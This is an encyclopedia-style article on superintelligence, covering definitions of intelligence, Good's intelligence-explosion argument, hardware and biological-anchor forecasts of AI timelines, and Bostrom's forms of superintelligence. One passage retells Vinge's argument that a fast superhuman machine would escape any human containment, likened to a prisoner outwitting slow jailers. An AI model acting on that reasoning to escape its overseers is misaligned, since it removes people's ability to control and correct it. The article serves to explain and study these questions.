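# Machine intelligence beyond the human level: whether it would differ in kind, and whether that can be forecast

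## What it means to exceed human intelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes him as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". No machine fits that description as of December 2026. Since at least the 1950s, people have argued about what would follow if one did, and whether it would do more than supply human thinking faster and more cheaply. They also disagree about how to forecast it. Some extrapolate the growth of computing power, while others hold that hardware trends are weak evidence of what a better mind could do, or of how quickly progress would run once such minds were doing the research.

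Both disputes presuppose some account of what intelligence is and of where the human level lies.

### Two accounts of intelligence

An IQ score places a person relative to a population, on a scale whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a scale doesn't work for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes constantly. They wanted an absolute measure, and they distilled a collection of psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

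To make the sentence precise, they let an agent (anything that acts) and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent answers with an action, and the agent's goal is to collect reward. In one of their examples a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins it may not be, and an intelligent player notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

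$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The term $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The measure is useful conceptually because it gives a continuous scale on which the human level is not a special point.

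In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that performance alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may play well without this ability, so its skill is better evidence of its programmers' intelligence. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. By this definition, if two learners start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

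The definition gives credit for how far a task departs from the practice examples, which Chollet called generalization difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{H(\textit{Sol} \mid \textit{TrainSol})}{H(\textit{Sol})}$$

*Sol* is the shortest program that solves the task well enough, *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and $H$ measures the length of the shortest description. The ratio is the share of the solution that a learner would still have to work out after mastering the practice examples. It is near 0 when the examples provide almost all of the solution and near 1 when they provide very little of it.

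The two accounts overlap because Legg and Hutter's agent starts without knowing its environment and has to learn in each one it is tested in. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI* that a fair comparison on Legg and Hutter's scale would test a learning method rather than a finished model. (The group works at Google DeepMind and includes Legg and Hutter.) Still, a machine could exceed people on one account and fall short of them on the other. For example, it might outscore every living expert at a task after reading more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes, yet need far more practice than a child to learn a new game.

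*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's definition, based on efficiency in learning and tied to a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle. A machine's effects on the world depend on its performance. But research consists largely of problems that nobody has practised on, so efficiency in learning directly affects whether machines could take it over.

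### The human range

At most tasks, "human level" is a wide band, the human range, which runs from a novice to the best living person. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines levels that reflect this spread. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

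Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against groups of people. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. In their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle match any machine by building it and asking it for the answer.

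The range of human intelligence also has many dimensions. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, represents each type of worker as a point in a space with one axis for each domain of work. The region spanned by the human points contains every average ability that an all-human firm could have. An AI inside this region counts as "minimal AGI", and a superintelligent one dominates the whole region. A machine can also surpass everyone in some domains and be mediocre in others.

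AI in December 2026 is uneven in this way. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers. In programming, Genewein and colleagues list cases where AI ported a 500,000-line codebase to another language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Yet OpenAI's agents, which finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks, fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving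 inference (running trained models), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. On ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, the best model completed 62.5%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*.

### Compute and takeoff

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Effective compute is that power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic, effective compute triples on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gains at about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

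*GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges that this single number combines two kinds of algorithmic progress. Some new methods reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, and others make new abilities possible. The second kind matters more for forecasting when machines will surpass the best humans.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. LessWrong's *intelligence explosion* notes that the "hard" and "soft" takeoffs of older writing differ only in speed. Because the human level is a range, takeoff has no precise starting point. It will be longer if measured from when machines match the median person than from when they match the best.

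### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic reason to expect a takeoff at all comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already remarked that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one. The famous version came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In outline:

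1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer still, and can repeat the step.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines that improve their successors. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this condition, which others often omit.

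Chalmers gives an argument for the phrase "better than itself" in step 3. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first such machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself.

The argument is valid, but it ranks the machines by intelligence without showing how large the differences are. Each machine could improve on its parent by less than its parent improved on the one before, and the series could level off a little above the human range without violating any of the four steps. The argument also doesn't establish how long each round takes. It compares machines with "any person", but large laboratories design AI systems, and a machine could surpass every individual and still design worse than a thousand engineers together. Chalmers adds that the argument requires intelligence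 to be comparable between systems, and that it holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention.

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument did not depend on the date. His guess that the machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

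### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s people discussed these matters under the name "the Singularity", which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized, but they meant different things by it. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim.

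| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
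| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than any human can apply their intelligence to raising intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

The last strong claim depends on each improvement triggering more than one other on average, just as a growing nuclear chain reaction depends on each fission triggering more than one other. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out, while at 1.1 the process can keep growing.

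The three core claims are compatible, and each makes the others more plausible. Accelerating change means technology can improve on the brain sooner. The brain has produced all earlier technology, so improving on it would change more than another invention would. A better source of technology would in turn keep the acceleration going.

The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of technology in 2099. The event horizon view holds that this is impossible, because the forecaster would have to predict what smarter minds will do. The intelligence explosion view holds that it is a mistake, because the curve reflects the pace of human engineers, and progress would speed up once machines did the engineering. These two views also conflict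 with each other, because if the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a surge that stops only at physical limits.

These conflicts all concern what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist. Vinge himself used the hardware trend to estimate when they would arrive, and wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This was consistent, because he relied on the trend only up to their arrival.

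### Hardware-focused and capability-focused analysts

The disagreement between the accelerating-change and intelligence-explosion views continues as a dispute about method. Hardware-focused analysts forecast AI mainly from trends in computing power and comparisons with the brain, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he estimated how soon computers would match the brain's raw power. Capability-focused analysts start from what minds can do and how ability feeds back into progress, and treat hardware as one input. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, took the capability-focused side when it described AI as a software problem that needed new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". Chalmers agreed that software was the biggest bottleneck.

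Genewein and colleagues separate two questions, which makes it easier to see where the two camps disagree: how much compute there will be at a given time, and how much ability that compute will produce. Compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or more, and they consider it the more tractable thing to forecast. The resulting ability is much harder to forecast. The same tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would raise ability by one step a year if each equal step required ten times as much effective compute as the one before, but would raise it tenfold a year if ability grew in proportion to effective compute.

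Hardware-focused analysts can answer that algorithms have also improved at a steady exponential rate, mostly through many small changes and few breakthroughs, so even progress that depends on insight seems to follow a trend. This is a fair point about the past decade, but human researchers found most of those improvements. Capability-focused analysts ask what happens to that rate when better researchers replace them.

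Old predictions do not settle the matter. In 1996, Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the date and the method. Chalmers, who distrusted hardware extrapolation, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. As of December 2026, that prediction looks much less safe than it did then.

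## Forecasting from computing power

To forecast AI from hardware, an analyst must estimate how much computing power a human-level mind requires and when that much will be affordable. Forecasters estimate the date by extending the trend in the cost of computing, which has fallen for over a century. The amount of computing power is harder to estimate because they have had no human-level machine to measure, so most have based their estimates on the human brain.

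### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job, so he could compare the two. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, the retina's work comes to

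$$10^6 \text{ points} \times 10 \text{ per second} \times 100 \text{ instructions} = 10^9 \text{ per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. That is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

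The extrapolation from retina to brain is the weakest step. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a specialised, highly optimised structure. He instead counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the relevant measure is the computation a brain accomplishes, regardless of how much switching that takes.

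Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program runs about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the near-even match as support for the estimate. This support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and 1/30 is the value that makes the two numbers agree. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible.

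Moravec based his date on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one for work a person could do. He therefore estimated when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, which left between 17 and 18 doublings. These would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, 2024 at one every 18 months, and 2033 at one every two years. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

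Because computing power grows exponentially, a tenfold error in the figure for the brain moves the forecast date by only three to seven years. A different assumption about who will pay can move it further. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted that in 1974 he put the brain at $10^{12}$ operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply them in about ten years. By the late 1990s he had raised his figure for the brain a hundredfold and cut the assumed budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000. The smaller budget accounted for most of the shift in his date from the mid-1980s to about 2030.

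### Was hardware really the bottleneck?

A correct date for the hardware helps to forecast AI only if AI arrives when the hardware does. As evidence that it would, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, pointed to a long stall in the field's history. AI researchers of the mid-1960s used $10 million machines, while those of the late 1980s used $10,000 workstations. Budgets shrank as fast as computers improved, so for thirty years AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the available power began to double yearly, and programs could soon read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

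The economist Robin Hanson doubted that these examples were typical. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for ability on those problems to improve with faster hardware. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computation and knowledge. He still held that, under the conditions of the time, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

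When Hanson pressed him, Moravec sketched a toy model. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have powerful enough machines in year 20. If funders dismissed all but ten and gave each of those ten a $10 million supercomputer, the machines would be powerful enough in year 14. But Moravec didn't think ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. This was a large concession, because the date then depends on the rate of discovery as well as the price of chips, and Moravec had a graph only for chips.

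### Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's window

Ray Kurzweil extended the curve much further. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) reports that Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. He projected that $1,000 would buy ten billion times the power of a brain by 2049, and that the same power would cost one cent by 2059. These dates require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months after 2023, and about every seven months after 2049. Kurzweil was extrapolating a curve that gets steeper, consistent with his view that technological change speeds up further change.

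At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same pace for decades after machines had matched people. Machines that thought thousands of times faster could do thousands of years of work on new chips in one year. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research was what would maintain that pace. His answer is coherent, because each doubling might be harder than the last and need more research. But the pace would hold only if the extra research matched the extra difficulty almost exactly for decades, and a curve that human engineers produced is no evidence that it would.

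Vinge relied less on the hardware trend. His window of 2005 to 2030 fits what he had heard at a 1992 workshop, where most participants agreed with Moravec that machines were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people supposed, which could leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further progress needed. He also expected that writing the software would involve many false starts, so a machine with human abilities would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

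He used the trend in chip prices to estimate roughly when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, but not to describe what would follow. For that he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind, and he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate further had run into "an opaque wall across the future".

### Biological anchors

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to run a mind. By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system for a moment. In a draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, rebuilt Moravec's method around training. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.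 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, summarised her model in 2022.

Cotra measured training in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has several reasonable answers, and she used six, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | What she took as the guide to training | Median FLOP | Weight |
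|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and feedback over years | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
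| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For comparison, Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The "horizon" is how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The result is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but it may take months when the model manages a business, and learning from each result then takes correspondingly more computation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

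Some of the anchors depend on bold assumptions. To estimate the total computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it was so low that, taken at face value, it implied a substantial chance that systems that already existed would have been transformative.

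The other part of the model covers what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Combining the two parts gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

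### The dispute of 2021

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken, and that neither better anchors nor wider error bars could fix it. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on three things: the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the amount of computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and he compared relying on it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, the brain shows how much computation natural selection needed, but natural selection's methods are very unlike an engineer's, so this reveals little about what engineers will need.

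To show what was wrong with the inference, he applied it to a different resource. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and comparing them on computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about that difference.

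Yudkowsky also argued that the errors would mostly make the forecast too late. Knowledge accumulates, so the computation required by the most efficient known way to build a mind can only fall, and a calculation based on the methods of 2020 should give too late a date. Cotra had included a term for better algorithms, but he thought it treated new ideas as if they only reduced the computation that old methods needed. If algorithms merely halve the required computation every two to three years, then a programmer limited to the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. The example is persuasive, because some discoveries make a practically impossible task possible, and a steady rate of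 improvement is a poor description of them.

The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He treats the model as a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI, an argument he developed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). If training one enormous network would work, and a developer could afford it by a certain year, then somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that year, either in that way or in some cheaper way that nobody had thought of in 2020. Unknown algorithms can only make the date earlier, so they don't undermine the model as an upper limit.

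The limit holds only if the enormous network would work. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He expected the exact design of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to stop improving soon after the next generation, however large developers made it. Karnofsky thought something not far from that design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Their main disagreement was over whether such a network would work, and arguments about brains could not settle it.

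His defence also supports less than Cotra concluded. An upper limit justifies "probably by the 2050s", but not "probably not before 2040". Cotra saw that her method would tend to give late dates, but she presented the result as a rough central estimate, partly because data, testing or regulation might cause delays that she hadn't modelled. Those worries are reasonable, but they rest on judgement, not on the anchors.

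A smaller dispute concerned Cotra's median of 2050, which was exactly thirty years away. Vinge had mentioned a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising machine intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky took the match as a sign that the number came from psychology. Karnofsky replied that the forecasts on record don't follow Platt's rule very closely. He added that if AI does arrive around the middle of the century, "a few decades" would have been a good answer for the past few decades, and Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 would look impressive compared with the common assumption that it was nowhere near.

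### The record as of 2026

Extrapolations of computing power have predicted hardware progress well. In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's speed at $10^{13}$ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010. By his account, several had passed it by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one that did for about six million dollars. Human-level AI did not follow. This is the clearest test of the claim that sufficient hardware is all a mind requires, and the claim failed, at least with Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain and the algorithms of the time.

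His later forecast has held up better. When he named the 2020s in 1998, many experienced AI researchers thought a few centuries more believable, and their estimate now looks much less accurate than his. He also expected learning to replace hand-written programs, and he expected companies to train systems on large central computers and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. He was less accurate about the economics, because he thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware since nobody would devote the most expensive machines to it. Developers have instead built giant data centres for AI.

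The period Vinge predicted ends in four years, and his dates now look like a far better guess than they did for most of the time since he made them.

Cotra's model can be checked more exactly, because each of its parts can be compared with what happened. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drew on a review by John Crox that used data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices were nearly right, but she had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. She and the researcher Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, had expected effective compute, which combines physical computing power with algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's figure is 10.7-fold, with physical computing power alone growing 3.6-fold.

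A rough calculation shows that the forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the anchor. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so in 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was about $3 \times 10^{11}$ times as large. Effective compute would grow by that factor in about 21 years at 3.6-fold a year, or 11 years at 10.7-fold. A thousandfold error in the anchor moves the date by only three to five years. The growth rate therefore caused most of the forecast's error, though critics spent much of their effort on the nematodes. Alexander adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result.

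Cotra set the growth rate too low. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Even the original rate amounts to only 68% a year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the gains, and hard ones at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

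By 2022 Cotra had accordingly brought her own median forward to 2040. Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into that version, it gave 2030. Forecasts built on current compute trends therefore point to human-level AI about twenty years earlier than Cotra's original forecast did. Epoch had urged caution about such trends in its 2022 summary, because a widely quoted earlier OpenAI analysis had overstated how fast training compute was growing. That warning was sensible, but the largest error in Cotra's forecast turned out to be understating that growth.

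This partly supports both sides of the 2021 dispute. Yudkowsky correctly identified the term for knowledge as the weak point, and it failed in the direction he predicted. But he also expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, which has not happened so far. Scaling laws, the regular relations between training compute and performance, have mostly held. The closest thing to a break came around 2024, when developers found that models could do much more if they used computation to reason before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. But it added a second way to increase ability that total training FLOP does not measure, which is the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about.

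The hardware method also relies on there being a single human level. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly covers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This image fits the AI of 2026 better than his single figure of 100 million MIPS does, because current models contribute to research mathematics but still fail at many everyday office jobs. If abilities arrive at different times, no single amount of computing power marks the human level, and a forecaster who names a year has to say which abilities it is for.

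### What a hardware date leaves out

A forecaster could correctly calculate the year in which developers can afford a human-level machine without learning anything about what lies above that level. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), a set of comments that Hanson invited, one contributor imagined that researchers could already model the mind of a small insect and in forty years would have a million times the memory and speed. The contributor remarked that this might give them only a lot of very fast insects. Anything better would require someone to invent better methods of design.

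The remark challenges Moravec's inference. He rated a 100-MIPS robot as the mental equal of a housefly, and his figure for a human brain was exactly a million times that. His arithmetic cannot show why the larger machine should have one human-like mind rather than a million fly-like ones. More computing power did lead to much more than fast insect-level machines, because researchers used it to train larger networks, which learned things that no programmer knew how to write down. Moravec had foreseen this too, but faster hardware only made such methods practical, and people still had to find them.

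Above the human level, there is no brain to use as an anchor. Kurzweil's $1,000 computer of 2049 might run ten billion minds of ordinary ability or one mind far more able than any person, and the price curve would be the same in either case. Cotra's threshold also leaves open whether the machines would be more able than people, because she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and a large enough workforce of human-level machines could have that effect.

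## Faster, more numerous or better: the ways of exceeding a human mind

Ten billion ordinary minds could outdo any person who has ever lived, and so could one much more capable mind, but the group and the single mind would be good at different things.

### Vinge's dog

Vinge drew the basic distinction in 1993, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of thought. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

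Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human's but faster. A strongly superhuman mind, he argued, would differ in more than speed. He couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

At a millionfold speed-up, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours. It would presumably learn a great deal about its surroundings but still have no words or numbers. This is an untested intuition, and part of it may come from the dog's limited memory. Later in the same essay, Vinge remarked that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which applies to a sped-up person as well. A fairer comparison would also give the dog unlimited memory, but it still seems unlikely to arrive at arithmetic, because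 it has no way to represent the problem.

Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak version, while the future would depend on the strong one.

### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

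Speed is the easiest form to picture. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one, reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rough argument that physics allows such speeds. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If reproducing one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The argument shows only what chips permit, not that anyone knows how to make them think like a person.

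To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagined a planet with today's technology and a million times Earth's population. If one Einstein appears for every ten billion people, the planet would have 700,000 of them, and he expected a great many new ideas. One participant objected in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count was informal, but on either explanation scientific output would grow much less than the number of scientists.

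Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence is nearly circular, because it relies on the phrase "qualitatively smarter", which itself needs explaining. The reading guide gives a more usable definition: a superintelligence that can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the work they can do. Bostrom illustrated the idea with the gap between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees, and with congenital amusia, a condition in which people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune. They lack the ability rather than being slow at it, and their general intelligence doesn't make up for it. There may be other abilities that all people lack without anyone having noticed.

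*Artificial Stupidity* proposes limiting an AI's memory and processing speed to keep it at or below the human level, but concedes that a machine running at human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

Bostrom compared the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. A mind's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is, and its indirect reach adds those it could solve after first creating other technologies or better minds. All three forms have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually build the other two, and humanity shares it if people can build any one of them. The forms differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that depend on one another, and numbers help most with work that divides into separate parts. Bostrom thought quality was in a vague sense the most capable form, because it could solve problems that the other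 two in practice could not.

Speed can usually replace numbers. The reading guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet: one person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, makes the limit exact. If a share $f$ of a job can be divided among $N$ workers and the rest must happen in sequence, then

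$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}.$$

If 95% of a job can be divided perfectly among workers and the rest can't be divided at all, a million workers finish it only about 20 times as fast as one. Speeding up one worker a million times makes the whole job a million times faster.

### A test for a difference in kind

A difference in kind is a gap in ability that the lesser mind cannot close with any practical amount of extra time or extra copies of itself. One test is to give the lesser mind a task that the greater mind can do, with unlimited paper and either a million times as long or a million copies of itself. If it still fails, the gap is a difference in kind for that task. The lesser mind must do the task itself, so it would not count if dogs evolved into something cleverer over a million generations, or if people built an AI to solve the problem.

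A million dogs are no closer to solving an algebraic equation than one dog. Dogs lack the ability altogether, so none of them can take even a first step that another could build on.

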